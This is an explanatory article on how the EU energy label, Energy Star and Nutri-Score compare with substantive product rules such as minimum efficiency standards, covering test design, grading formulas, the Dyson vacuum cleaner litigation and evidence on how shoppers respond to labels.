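# Standardised symbols and substantive obligations in technology regulation

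## Marks, duties and the ways one can replace the other

Governments have two broad ways to influence the products that firms sell. They can make a firm display something, such as a grade, a warning or a notice, or they can make the product itself reach some level of performance. The European Union does both for refrigerators. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (European Commission, 2019) requires the maker to supply an energy label that places the refrigerator in a class from A to G, and requires the shop to display that label. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2019* (European Commission, 2019) keeps inefficient models off the market by capping the energy efficiency index, which is a model's yearly electricity use as a percentage of a reference figure for appliances of its size and type. For ordinary refrigerators the cap was 125 from March 2021 and has been 100 since March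 2024.

Because the two laws use the same index, the cap in one excludes whole classes on the other's label. Class F runs from 100 to 125 and class G covers everything above 125, so makers can no longer put new ordinary refrigerators of either class on the EU market. The label still shows seven classes, but new ordinary models can only be in five of them. Wine coolers have a looser cap and can still be in F or G. All of these numbers may change. The European Commission's *Commission consults on energy labelling and ecodesign of household and commercial fridges* (2025) opened a consultation on both laws that ran until February 2026.

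The EU sets design requirements for more than 30 product groups, but only 15 of those also have an energy label, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026).

### Kinds of mark and kinds of duty

A standardised mark is a symbol, grade, notice or form with a look and meaning set by a rule or scheme, so that people can compare it across products. A comparative mark, such as the energy label, ranks products on a scale. An endorsement mark, such as the American efficiency badge Energy Star, has no scale, and a product either earns it or lacks it. A warning mark appears only when a product crosses a harmful threshold, such as a given amount of salt per serving. A mark's fixed meaning matters more than its medium. The European Parliament's *Energy and tyre labelling* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal that would allow exceptions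 to the duty to pack a printed label with every unit, while keeping the aim of informing buyers.

Marks also differ in who decides that a product will carry one. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics, separates mandatory disclosure, such as the fuel economy figures that American car makers must report, from voluntary schemes that an industry runs, such as the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association of America. Outside bodies also grade products for their own reasons, and some, such as *Consumer Reports*, can do so without the seller's consent.

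A substantive obligation is a legal duty concerning the product or the conduct itself, such as a limit, a ban or a required safeguard. The refrigerator cap is a minimum standard, which bars products below a set level of performance from sale. Dranove and Jin note that a minimum standard measures quality but does not distinguish among products above the line, whereas disclosure, as with a mark, does distinguish among them but has no direct effect on who may sell. Under a mark alone, a class E refrigerator can stay on sale for as long as customers buy it.

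Between the two lie procedural duties, which oblige a firm to take a step without requiring a particular result. A website that must ask visitors before tracking them has such a duty, as does an AI developer that must publish a document describing its model. These duties bind conduct, since a firm breaks the law by not asking or not publishing. But a firm can comply fully and still track as many people, or release as faulty a model, as before. The refrigerator laws combine all three. Makers must enter technical documentation in a database (procedural), mark each freezer compartment with its number of stars (a mark), and keep thermostats and certain other spare parts available to professional repairers for seven years after the last unit goes on the market (substantive).

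### The problems these tools address

The classic argument for doing something about product information comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which considers what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example of used cars, suppose that quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a potential buyer. If both sides could see x, and buyers had enough money, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

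If only the owner can see x, then at a price of 1 only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them too. At any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p, so no car sells.

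Akerlof named guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licensing as institutions that counteract the problem. His numbers also allow a comparison he did not make, between a mark and a minimum standard. A truthful grade on every car reveals x and revives the whole market. A minimum standard that bars cars with x below two thirds revives the market for the rest, without buyers learning anything about a particular car. At a price of 2, every remaining owner will sell, and average quality is four thirds, which a buyer values at exactly 2. But the standard removes the bottom third of the cars, which some buyers would gladly have bought at a low price. With a laxer standard of one half, trade stops at a price of 1.5, and the best quarter of the original stock stays with its owners. Both the grade and the standard require someone who can measure x.

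Regulation also addresses harm to people other than the buyer, and the case for a mark is weaker there. Generating electricity for a refrigerator pollutes air that other people breathe. A buyer who understands this still has no private reason to pay for a cleaner model, beyond conscience or a lower electricity bill. If attackers take over an internet-connected camera and use it against strangers, the owner may never notice, and so may have no similar financial reason to choose a more secure model. A substantive obligation does not depend on the buyer caring about harm to others.

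Buyers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose one refrigerator uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year and another uses 200 but costs €150 more. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the more efficient model saves €30 a year and pays for itself in five years, but a shopper who looks only at the price tag will pass it over. A mark can show shoppers the running cost while they are choosing, but it still relies on their attention, which was lacking in the first place. A minimum standard prevents the mistake by taking the less efficient model off the market. That also takes it away from buyers for whom it was the right choice, such as the owner of a holiday cottage who runs the refrigerator two months a year and would need thirty years to recover the €150.

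### Why sellers might disclose unprompted, and why many do not

If good sellers lose when quality is hidden, they have a motive to reveal it, and economists once had a strong argument that regulators could leave disclosure to them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that sellers reveal everything when disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it.

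If four sellers have products worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 and none discloses its quality, buyers will pay only the average, 7. The seller of the 10 therefore gains by proving its quality. Buyers then know that a silent seller has an 8, a 6 or a 4, and offer 6, so the seller of the 8 discloses too. The offer to the remaining two drops to 5, the seller of the 6 discloses, and buyers can infer that the last seller has the 4. Economists call this process unraveling. It depends on sceptical buyers, who assume that anyone holding back information has bad news. Milgrom's model also depends on a rule that sellers may conceal facts but may not misreport them, which he suggests could come from product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. So even the argument for leaving disclosure to the market may need a substantive obligation not to lie.

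Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong, and describe what happens when they fail. The simplest case is when proof costs money. If it costs 1.5 in the example above, the sellers of the 10 and the 8 still pay for it. The seller of the 6 would spend 1.5 to raise the price from 5 to 6, so it stays silent, as does the seller of the 4. Only sellers whose quality is above some threshold disclose it.

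Sellers can also profit from silence when buyers treat a silent seller as average. If buyers keep offering 7 whatever the others reveal, the sellers of the 6 and the 4 can stay quiet and collect more than their goods are worth. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until a regulation required it, and suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average when it publishes nothing. Rival sellers may both prefer silence because open comparison would sharpen price competition. A whole industry can also share a reason to keep quiet. A cigarette maker whose brand is less harmful than the rest gains little by publishing the long-term harm, since the news would put people off smoking altogether.

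These failures justify mandatory marks in some cases more than others. When cost is the only obstacle, making marks compulsory can waste money. Forcing the sellers of the 6 and the 4 to pay 1.5 each would only move one unit of price from the worse seller to the better one, at a total cost of 3 units, unless the information also changed what people buy or what firms make. Dranove and Jin report a 1982 model by Boyan Jovanovic with the same result. They also explain that when it is expensive to find out about quality, a duty to publish every finding can lead a firm to investigate less. A drug company, for example, may run fewer studies of side effects. Firms may also invest in the quality that the mark measures and cut back on qualities it leaves out.

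### The choice channel and the product channel

Whether a mark is worth having therefore depends on what buyers and makers do differently because of it, and it helps to count these separately. Call a product's market share s and its harm h, which for a refrigerator could be its yearly electricity use. Average harm is the sum of s times h over all products. Let s and h be the values without the mark, and s' and h' the values with it. Adding and subtracting the sum of s'h splits the change in average harm into two parts:

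change in average harm = Σ(s' − s)h + Σs'(h' − h)

The first sum is the choice channel, the part of the effect that comes from people choosing different products. The second is the product channel, the part that comes from makers changing their products. The two refrigerators from before, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, give these figures:

| Stage | First model | Second model | Average (kWh a year) |
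|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mark | 0.6 × 300 | 0.4 × 200 | 260 |
| Some buyers switch | 0.5 × 300 | 0.5 × 200 | 250 |
| The first maker improves its model | 0.5 × 260 | 0.5 × 200 | 230 |

The choice channel accounts for a fall of 10 and the product channel for a fall of 20. The total of 30 is fixed, but the split depends partly on a convention about which change to count first. Counting the product change first, at the old shares, attributes 24 to it and only 6 to switching. Studies that use different orders can therefore report different splits from the same facts.

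The comparison has to be with a world without the mark, not with the year before the mark arrived, since refrigerators tend to improve anyway. The h in the formula is actual harm, so if a maker finds a way to score better on the test while the appliance draws just as much power in a kitchen, h' equals h and the product channel is zero, whatever the label shows. When a maker withdraws a model, its share falls to zero and the formula counts the change in the first sum, even though no customer's preferences changed. The formula gives an average, so total use can rise while the average falls. If sales rise from 100 refrigerators to 115 while the average falls from 260 to 230 kilowatt-hours, total use rises from 26,000 to 26,450 kilowatt-hours.

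### Three kinds of substitution

A mark can lower average harm and still leave people worse off than they would have been without it, if it replaces something more substantive. This substitution can happen in a legislature, a firm or a user's thinking.

In political substitution, a mark replaces a rule, as when legislators who were ready to cap the electricity a refrigerator may use settle for a label. In organisational substitution, it replaces real work inside a firm, as when a safety team spends the weeks before a launch completing the paperwork for a badge instead of repairing the faults its own tests found. In mental substitution, it replaces the user's own judgement, as when someone sees a security badge on a home camera and never changes the default password.

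Each kind of substitution needs its own evidence. Organisational substitution should show up in the product channel, as a smaller improvement than the firm would have made without the mark or as a product that gets worse. Mental substitution can raise harm without any change in the product, because h depends on how people use the product as well as how it is made. Political substitution does not appear in the formula, because the right comparison is with another policy. In the example, the label cut average use from 260 to 230. If lawmakers had been about to ban anything above 200, and buyers of the first model had moved to the second, the average would have fallen to 200. By replacing the ban, the label would have prevented a further cut of 30, as large as the one it achieved. Showing this requires evidence that the ban was coming, which is usually the hard part.

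Marks can also lead to rules. In 2000, the United States mandated disclosure of cars' rollover risk, and Dranove and Jin credit that disclosure with helping to bring about the minimum performance standards for rollovers that came in 2005.

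## Turning a test result into a symbol

A mark can steer buyers or makers towards less harmful products only if it reflects how harmful the products are. To create one, officials choose a quantity to report, set a test for it, turn the result into an index, divide the index into classes and design a symbol. Each of these decisions discards information that some buyers could have used.

### From a refrigerator to a letter

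A refrigerator's class is based on the electricity it uses in a year, not on its durability or how well it preserves food. The European Commission's labelling regulation called for a review by December 2025 of whether to cover "circular economy aspects", such as repair and reuse, and whether to add icons that could help households waste less food.

To measure electricity use, the maker runs the appliance in a room at 16 °C and again at 32 °C, with the fresh food compartment at 4 °C and the freezer at −18 °C. For a fridge-freezer, the yearly figure is 365 times the average of the two daily results, plus the electricity used by certain heaters that prevent condensation. The two room temperatures average 24 °C, which is warm for a kitchen. The extra heat approximates the work of cooling warm food.

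Averaging can mislead an owner whose home is unusually warm or cool. Suppose one model uses 0.30 kilowatt-hours a day at 16 °C and 0.80 at 32 °C, while another uses 0.35 and 0.70. The second has the lower yearly figure, 192 kilowatt-hours against 201, but in a storeroom that stays at 16 °C it would use 128 a year and the first would use 110. Makers must enter both daily results in the EU's product database, but the label shows only the combined figure.

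Next comes the index. If the class depended on yearly use alone, small refrigerators would nearly always beat large ones, so the energy efficiency index relates each model's use to a reference figure. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2020) sets out the formula for the reference:

reference use = C × D × Σ Ac × Bc × (Vc / V) × (Nc + V × rc × Mc)

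The sum runs over the compartments. Vc is a compartment's volume and V the total volume, both in litres. Nc is a fixed allowance, 75 for fresh food and 138 for a freezer. Mc is an allowance per litre, 0.12 for fresh food and 0.15 for a freezer, and rc scales it by how cold the compartment has to be, from 1.00 for fresh food to 2.10 for a freezer. Ac adds 10% for a self-defrosting freezer. Bc adds a few per cent for built-in models, and D adds a few per cent for appliances with at least three doors and three compartments. C adjusts for cabinets that combine cold and frozen compartments.

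Samsung's *Product Information Sheet* for the RB34T670DWW, a freestanding fridge-freezer, lists 230 litres for fresh food, 114 litres of freezer, automatic defrosting in both and 204 kilowatt-hours a year. D and Bc are 1 for this model, which leaves the following calculation:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | 230/344 × (75 + 344 × 1.00 × 0.12) | 77.75 |
| Freezer | 1.10 × 114/344 × (138 + 344 × 2.10 × 0.15) | 89.81 |
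| C | 1.87 − 1.0275 × 114/344 | 1.5295 |
| Reference use | 1.5295 × (77.75 + 89.81) | 256.3 kWh |
| Index | 204 / 256.3 | 79.6% |

Class A ends at an index of 41, B at 51, C at 64, D at 80, E at 100 and F at 125. The model is therefore a D, as Samsung declares. Another two kilowatt-hours a year would have made it an E. (The table as first published started class B at 42, so a refrigerator with an index of 41.5 had no class at all until the Commission corrected the slip in February 2020.)

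Each limit is about 25% above the one before. For a refrigerator with this reference figure, class D runs from 164 to 205 kilowatt-hours, and a buyer who looks only at the letter cannot tell a model at one end from a model at the other. Makers have good reason to design models that score just inside a limit, as a later section discusses. Samsung's *Product Information Sheet* for a built-in model, the BRB30705EWW, lists an index of exactly 100, the highest value that class E and the EU's current cap allow.

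Because the index is relative, a larger appliance can get a better letter while using more power. LG's *Product information sheet* (2022) describes a 254-litre fridge-freezer that uses 240 kilowatt-hours a year and has an index of 119, which puts it in class F. A model with twice the Samsung's volume in each compartment would have a reference of 359 kilowatt-hours. It could use 280 a year, 40 more than the LG, and still be a D, two classes higher. Doubling the volume raises the allowance by only 40%, because part of the allowance is fixed.

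That is reasonable for someone who has already decided how big a refrigerator they need. It is less helpful if the aim is to cut electricity use, because a household that replaces a small D with a very large D sees the same letter. The label makes up for this by showing yearly consumption in type almost as large as the letter. But the regulation only requires advertisements to show the class and the range of classes, and it lets online shops put just a coloured arrow beside the price and show the full label when the buyer clicks.

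### How the scale filled up

The letters have also changed meaning over time. The EU introduced the A to G scale in a 1992 directive, and refrigerators have carried a label since January 1995. As models improved, they clustered in the highest classes, and the label no longer distinguished between them. *Overcoming fear of the unknown … rescaling categorical energy labels in Europe* (Baton, Scholand and colleagues, 2015) attributes this problem to the scale's closed top.

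A 2010 directive allowed three new classes, A+, A++ and A+++, instead of moving the limits. It kept the total at seven in principle, so most of the revised labels ran from A+++ to D. The television label that the EU adopted that year still ran from A to G. For a time, an A was therefore the best possible class for a television and the fourth best for many other appliances.

The new classes soon filled up as well. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) covers refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022, and A+ was the least efficient class in its data under the old label. Buyers who took A+ for an excellent grade were choosing from the bottom of the range. Baton and colleagues had warned that buyers might pay extra for a model that only just met the legal minimum.

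On 1 March 2021 refrigerators went back to a scale from A to G, with stricter limits. The Commission set the limits so that class A would be empty at first and B and C nearly empty, which left room for better models. According to Doganoglu and colleagues, a refrigerator rated A+++ on the old scale could get anything from a B to an F on the new one. Shops had 14 working days to swap the labels, though the appliances themselves had not changed.

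### Scoring a food

Electricity is measured in a single unit, but grading the healthiness of food means adding up sugar, salt, fibre and other things that have no common measure. The Nutri-Score is a voluntary mark for the front of food packs, with five letters from a dark green A to a dark orange E, and seven European countries have adopted it. Julia, who chairs the mark's scientific committee, traces it in *Nutri-Score algorithm* to an earlier points system of Britain's Food Standards Agency and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom.

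Santé publique France's *Nutri-Score Questions & Answers* (2024), from the French public health agency that owns the mark, sets out the current algorithm, which began to apply in January 2024. For most foods, the maker starts with the contents of 100 grams and awards unfavourable points for four things:

- energy: one point for each 335 kilojoules, up to 10
- saturated fat: one point for each gram, up to 10
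- sugars: up to 15 points, the first above 3.4 grams and the last above 51
- salt: one point for each 0.2 grams, up to 20

The maker then subtracts up to 7 points for protein, up to 5 for fibre and up to 5 for fruit, vegetables and legumes. Fruit, vegetables and legumes earn points only if they make up more than 40% of the food. If the unfavourable points reach 11, protein no longer counts, except in cheese. Red meat can earn at most 2 points for protein. A final score of 0 or less is an A, 1 or 2 a B, 3 to 10 a C, 11 to 18 a D, and anything higher an E. Drinks have their own table, and fats, oils, nuts and seeds have another. Water is the only drink that can be an A.

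The table shows scores for an invented breakfast cereal, the same cereal with one gram less sugar, and an invented crispbread. None of them contains fruit, vegetables or legumes.

| Per 100 g | Cereal | Cereal, less sugar | Crispbread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,600 kJ: 4 | 1,600 kJ: 4 | 1,400 kJ: 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1.5 g: 1 | 1.5 g: 1 | 1.2 g: 1 |
| Sugars | 18 g: 5 | 17 g: 4 | 2 g: 0 |
| Salt | 0.3 g: 1 | 0.3 g: 1 | 1.3 g: 6 |
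| Unfavourable points | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Fibre | 8 g: −5 | 8 g: −5 | 15 g: −5 |
| Protein | 10 g: not counted | 10 g: −4 | 10 g: not counted |
| Score and letter | 6, C | 1, B | 6, C |

One gram of sugar changes the cereal's score by five points, because it also determines whether the protein counts. The cereal and the crispbread have the same score for different reasons. Someone with high blood pressure would want to know that the crispbread has more than four times as much salt as the cereal, but the letter doesn't show this.

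The weights in Nutri-Score are judgements. *Nutri-Score 2023 update* (2024) compared the mark with national dietary guidelines, drew up possible changes and tested them on databases of branded products in four countries. Changes were judged by how well they agreed with the guidelines, so the letter can be no better than the guidelines are. According to *Nutri-Score update* by CRESS, a French epidemiology research centre, the committee raised the penalty for sugar partly because a European Food Safety Authority report had found no level of sugar intake free of risk. Sweeteners add four penalty points to a drink's score but none to a solid food's. The aim is to stop drinks makers from replacing sugar with sweetener when they could make drinks less sweet.

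### The dispute over traditional foods

Italy's government has been the most prominent opponent of the Nutri-Score. It objects that the mark gives poor grades to traditional foods that people eat in small amounts, such as Parmesan, cured ham and olive oil. French makers of Roquefort have made a similar complaint.

A hard cheese might contain 1,650 kilojoules, 20 grams of saturated fat, 1.5 grams of salt and 27 grams of protein per 100 grams. The algorithm gives it 21 unfavourable points and subtracts 7 for protein, so it scores 14 and is graded D. Without the exception for cheese, it would be graded E.

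The critics' best point is that scoring food per 100 grams ignores portion size. A 30-gram piece of this cheese contains 0.45 grams of salt, while a 400-gram ready meal with 0.7 grams of salt per 100 grams contains 2.8 grams. The meal has six times as much salt but gets 3 points for it, while the cheese gets 7. Defenders can reply that people choose their own portions, and that makers could improve a portion-based grade by declaring smaller portions. A fixed weight also matches the nutrition table that EU law already requires on the pack, which lets authorities check the letter. The scientific committee could not have settled the matter, because the participating countries had told it to keep the 100-gram basis and to use one method across foods.

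The committee changed the treatment of oils. An olive oil with 14 grams of saturated fat per 100 grams now gets 5 unfavourable points, then loses 5 because the rules count olive oil as a vegetable. Its score of 0 is a B on the scale for fats. Olive oil was a C under the previous algorithm.

Much of the disagreement is about which comparison the letter is meant to support. The energy label compares refrigerators of similar size and type, so its letter indicates little about total electricity use. The Nutri-Score compares the nutritional content of nearly all foods for the same weight. It is useful for choosing between two breakfast cereals but a poor guide to whether Parmesan fits into a diet. It may not help much in choosing between cheeses either, if most hard ones get a D or an E.

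### Vacuum cleaners with nothing in them

A test can also measure the right quantity under the wrong conditions. From September 2014 vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry an energy label, and the Commission based its figures on tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, challenged the rules in court, arguing that a bag clogs as it fills, so the test made bagged machines look better than they were in use. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case* reports that Dyson also argued that a reproducible test with a dust-loaded receptacle already existed.

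The Commission defended the empty-receptacle test as reproducible. It had left the choice of method to the European standards body for electrical products, and it argued that all of that body's studies found that only an empty receptacle gave comparable results in different laboratories. This is a serious argument, since a label cannot rank products if its figures depend on the laboratory. But the Commission did require dust-loaded tests in another regulation, for the durability of vacuum cleaner motors.

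The General Court of the European Union (2015) dismissed Dyson's case. Two years later the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside part of that judgment and sent the case back. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled the entire labelling regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test.

The 2010 directive provided for informing buyers about consumption "during use". The courts interpreted this wording as requiring a test in conditions as close as possible to actual use, with the receptacle filled to some level. The test also had to be scientifically valid and give buyers accurate information. The Commission's method did not reflect actual use closely enough, so the General Court never decided whether a good dust-loaded test existed. It noted that if none did, the Commission could have asked lawmakers to change the directive. Dyson later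 sought compensation for lost sales, but the General Court dismissed its claim in 2021.

The ruling interprets one directive and does not set a general rule about testing, but it rests on a distinction that applies to every mark. Test performance is what a product does under the test's fixed conditions, while performance in use is what it does for its owner. The two always differ somewhat. If every refrigerator used 20% more electricity at home than in the laboratory, the label would understate consumption but still rank the models correctly.

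The ranking fails when the gap between test and real use depends on the design. Suppose a bagged cleaner uses 30 kilowatt-hours a year in an empty test and a bagless one uses 33, but with dust inside, the bagged one needs 38 to clean the same floors and the bagless one needs 34. The label would then steer buyers to the less efficient machine and reward makers for improving empty-test results instead of efficiency in use. Dyson made this kind of complaint, and a later section covers the same question for tests of AI models.

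Manufacturers can also widen the gap on purpose. The refrigerator regulation treats a model as non-compliant if it can detect a test and change its behaviour to get a better result. This ban does not seem to cover manufacturers that tune a compressor to run best at 16 and 32 °C.

### Keeping a mark close to what matters

A mark's classes must be wide enough for the test to distinguish them. When national authorities check a refrigerator, they accept a unit that uses up to 10% more than the maker declared. If it uses more than that, they test three others and apply the same margin to the average. The Samsung could therefore use 224 kilowatt-hours in the test and pass, although at that level its index would be 87 and its class E. Makers are not allowed to use the margin when setting their declared figures, but one that did would be hard to catch. In China, according to Baton and colleagues,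 officials give a product's label five levels if the range of efficiency is wide enough after allowing for test error, and three if not. The Chinese label also leaves out levels too inefficient to be legal, while the EU's keeps classes F and G.

The scale also needs a rule for moving before its top grades fill up. Australia's star label gives one star at the minimum standard and about three and a half to the best model on the market, with the aim that few models will reach five stars within five years. *Evolving the EU Energy Label*, from CLASP, a non-profit that works on appliance efficiency, recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a rescaling and using a compulsory product database to detect it. After a rescaling, buyers need to be able to tell which version of the scale a label uses. In Australian focus groups, a year on the label worked better than a new colour or symbol. The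 EU refrigerator label identifies its rules only by the number of the regulation, in six-point type. The Nutri-Score's owners let makers add the words "New calculation" for a limited period and gave some products 24 months to switch, so packs with letters from both algorithms could share a shelf.

It also helps to keep the measurements behind a letter grade easy to find. A shopper with a small kitchen can then compare kilowatt-hours directly, and one with high blood pressure can check the salt content on the back of the crispbread packet.

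## What people do when they see a mark

An energy label on a refrigerator can change a purchase only if the buyer notices it, understands it, believes it and gives it more weight than price, size or habit. Some buyers drop out at each step. If half of a shop's customers notice the label, 60% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it and a quarter of those change their choice because of it, the label changes 6% of purchases.

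Researchers study these steps in three ways. In a stated-choice study, people pick the product they would buy without spending any money. In an incentivised experiment, they may have to pay for what they pick. Purchase data record what people bought in real shops. Stated-choice studies show the label to every participant, often with little else to look at, so they mostly don't test whether people would notice it.

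### Noticing

Jones, Schein and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, surveyed 3,044 people for the British government and interviewed ten. The interviewees knew where to find energy labels, but almost all said they did not focus on them when choosing an appliance. They looked first at price, size and features.

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used sales from a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011 to estimate how many refrigerator buyers ignore energy use. He could not observe attention directly, so he inferred it from whether buyers' choices varied with the local price of electricity or changed when a model lost its Energy Star badge. Buyers who responded to neither had apparently ignored energy. He put their share at 45% among households with incomes below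 $50,000, 41% between $50,000 and $100,000, and 27% above $100,000.

Extra detail can make a label less effective. Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, asked about 5,000 German household heads to choose between pairs of refrigerators. Some saw only the price, the energy efficiency class and the yearly electricity use. Others also saw a photograph and the compartment sizes and noise levels that the real EU label includes. The extra details lowered the share choosing the more efficient model from 86% to about 84%.

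The label's position on a web page seems to matter less. CLASP's *Collecting consumer-based evidence for online labelling compliance in the EU* (2024) tested six positions and found no significant difference in the efficiency of people's choices. Timing may matter more. *Energy efficiency of consideration sets and choices* found that an online label that showed the scale's range worked best while shoppers were still making a shortlist, and among those who cared little about efficiency.

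In *Awareness and Impact of Energy Labels on Purchases of Household Appliances*, Barahona-Varon, Doganoglu and Grzybowski (2024) analysed a 2019 survey of 27,438 people across the EU. They found that personal characteristics such as age, education and financial stability had more effect on whether labels influenced people's purchases than on whether people knew the labels.

### Understanding

Many of the British interviewees understood the letters and colours but found kilowatt-hours confusing. About 30% of the German participants said they had no idea of the average price of electricity, which people need to convert kilowatt-hours into money.

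Jones and colleagues therefore tested a label that replaced the kilowatt-hours with the product's lifetime running cost and average lifespan. The share of people choosing the more efficient product rose by 14 percentage points for light bulbs, 10 for fridge-freezers, 7 for space heaters and 5 for induction hobs. Participants only said which product they would choose, and the researchers regard the effects as likely upper bounds. They also set the prices so that about half of the people shown the ordinary label would choose the efficient product, which makes any effect easier to detect.

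The fridge-freezer result is odd. The efficient model cost £275 more and, by the label's figures, saved only £221 over its life, yet the label still made people more likely to choose it. Some may have taken low running costs as a sign of quality, or liked the idea of saving without doing the sum. (The label's figures imply electricity at less than 10 pence a kilowatt-hour, well below what British households were paying, so the efficient model might have paid for itself in practice.)

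Letters can mislead too. Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026), in *Which Energy Label Did That Appliance Have Again?*, asked people to rate how environmentally friendly seven appliances were, each shown with its energy class. After a minute of arithmetic, participants were unexpectedly asked to recall which class belonged to which appliance. People who saw the EU's old scale rated all the A+ classes as environmentally friendly. They also remembered the classes less accurately, and made larger mistakes, than people who saw the A to G scale. Some product types in the EU still carry the old scale.

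### Believing too much

Distrust does not seem to be the main problem with energy labels, which participants in the British survey generally found credible. More often, buyers give the letter more weight than the measurement behind it deserves. Andor and colleagues designed their pairs of refrigerators to test this:

| Extra price | Electricity saved a year | Classes | Chose the efficient model | Chose it when the label added yearly running cost |
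|---|---|---|---|---|
| €70 | 40 kWh | A+++ against A++ | 85% | 88% |
| €70 | 60 kWh | A++ against A+ | 87% | 90% |
| €70 | 40 kWh | A+ for both | 71% | 78% |
| €30 | 1 kWh | A++ against A+ | 66% | 61% |

In the last pair, the two models were on either side of a class limit. A difference of one kilowatt-hour a year is worth about €4 over a refrigerator's 14-year life, yet two thirds of people would pay €30 for the better class. Adding the running cost to the label reduced that share by only 4 points, even though it showed the same €43 a year for both models. Green voters were not clearly more likely to pay for the class, which counts against the idea that people were buying it to show concern for the environment.

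The letter also encouraged good decisions. The first and third pairs offered the same bargain, €70 for a saving worth about €160 over 14 years. When the classes differed, 85% took it, and when they were the same, 71% did (though the third pair also had higher prices overall). Showing the running cost made people more likely to accept this bargain and less likely to pay extra when there was no real saving. Some people had been using the letter instead of working out what the refrigerator would cost them, which is known as mental substitution.

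Houde's data suggest that the same thing happens in real purchases. American refrigerators carry a compulsory yellow label, EnergyGuide, showing yearly electricity use and its cost at the national average price. The more efficient ones can also carry Energy Star, which from 2009 to 2011 required at least 20% better efficiency than the legal minimum. In Houde's model, buyers can ignore energy, look for the star, or work out their local running cost. Between 10% and 21% of each income group relied on the star. Those buyers would pay $163 extra for it in the lowest income group and more than $400 in the other two, on top of the value of the energy that certified models save on average.

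The star helps people who would otherwise have ignored energy use, but it also gives people who would have worked out the energy cost a reason to stop early. Houde calls this effect crowding out. He calculated that buyers would have been $5 to $12 better off without Energy Star if the same models had been on sale at the same prices.

The loss is tiny, and it depends on treating the premium for the star as a mistake. If buyers enjoy owning a certified refrigerator, the loss shrinks or disappears. Houde's model predicts the crowding out, but Houde did not observe anyone reading the yellow label less closely. *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) cites a field experiment in Italy which found that shoppers made almost optimal choices from the letter grades alone.

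### Acting on new letters

The EU returned to the A to G scale in 2021. Three years earlier, Faure and colleagues ran a stated-choice study with 1,099 German adults to test how much the letters matter. One group saw refrigerators labelled with the old classes A+, A++ and A+++, another saw the same refrigerators labelled G, E and B, and a third saw both labels.

People would pay €331 more for the best class than for the worst with the old label, and €564 more with the new one. The researchers predicted that the new label would raise the best class's share of sales from 37% to 53% and cut the worst class's from 32% to 22%. Showing both labels produced no gain, possibly because people dismissed information that seemed inconsistent.

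Böning, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions*, looked at actual purchases of about 1,100 refrigerator and freezer models from nine online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. They compared the six months before the relabelling with six months after it, leaving out a 12-week transition. The combined share of purchases going to models regraded F or G, many of which had been A++, fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of a typical F or G model fell by around 10%. The estimates for classes A to D and for E were mostly too imprecise to show whether buyers had moved to the top of the scale, as Faure and colleagues predicted, or just away from the bottom.

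These results are preliminary. The researchers did not know which label each buyer saw, no group of shops kept the old label for comparison, and the period included pandemic lockdowns. The new rules also changed the consumption figure on the label, which went up for models that fell from A++ to F, so some buyers may have reacted to the number instead of the letter.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

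In a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and others, people shopped for their households from a catalogue of 290 products, then shopped again with nutrition labels added. They had to buy a random selection of what they chose. All five labels tested improved the nutritional quality of the baskets, and the Nutri-Score improved it most.

*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of that experiment. For ten weeks in 2016, staff put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 breads, pastries, fresh prepared foods and canned meals in 40 French supermarkets. Each of four labels went to ten randomly chosen shops, and another 20 shops had none. The researchers compared loyalty-card purchases with those from the same weeks a year earlier.

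The Nutri-Score was again the best of the four. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%, but had no detectable effect on purchases of the other labelled products, including the least healthy third. The average score of the labelled food people bought improved by 0.142 points, or 2.5%, which is roughly what a food would gain by having a seventh of a gram less saturated fat per 100 grams. An improvement that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The trial measured quality with the British points system from which the Nutri-Score was developed, which may have favoured the Nutri-Score over the other labels.

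On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Laboratory studies seem better at predicting which label will work best than how well it will work. Jones and colleagues noticed the same pattern in three earlier projects that followed an online experiment with a field trial.

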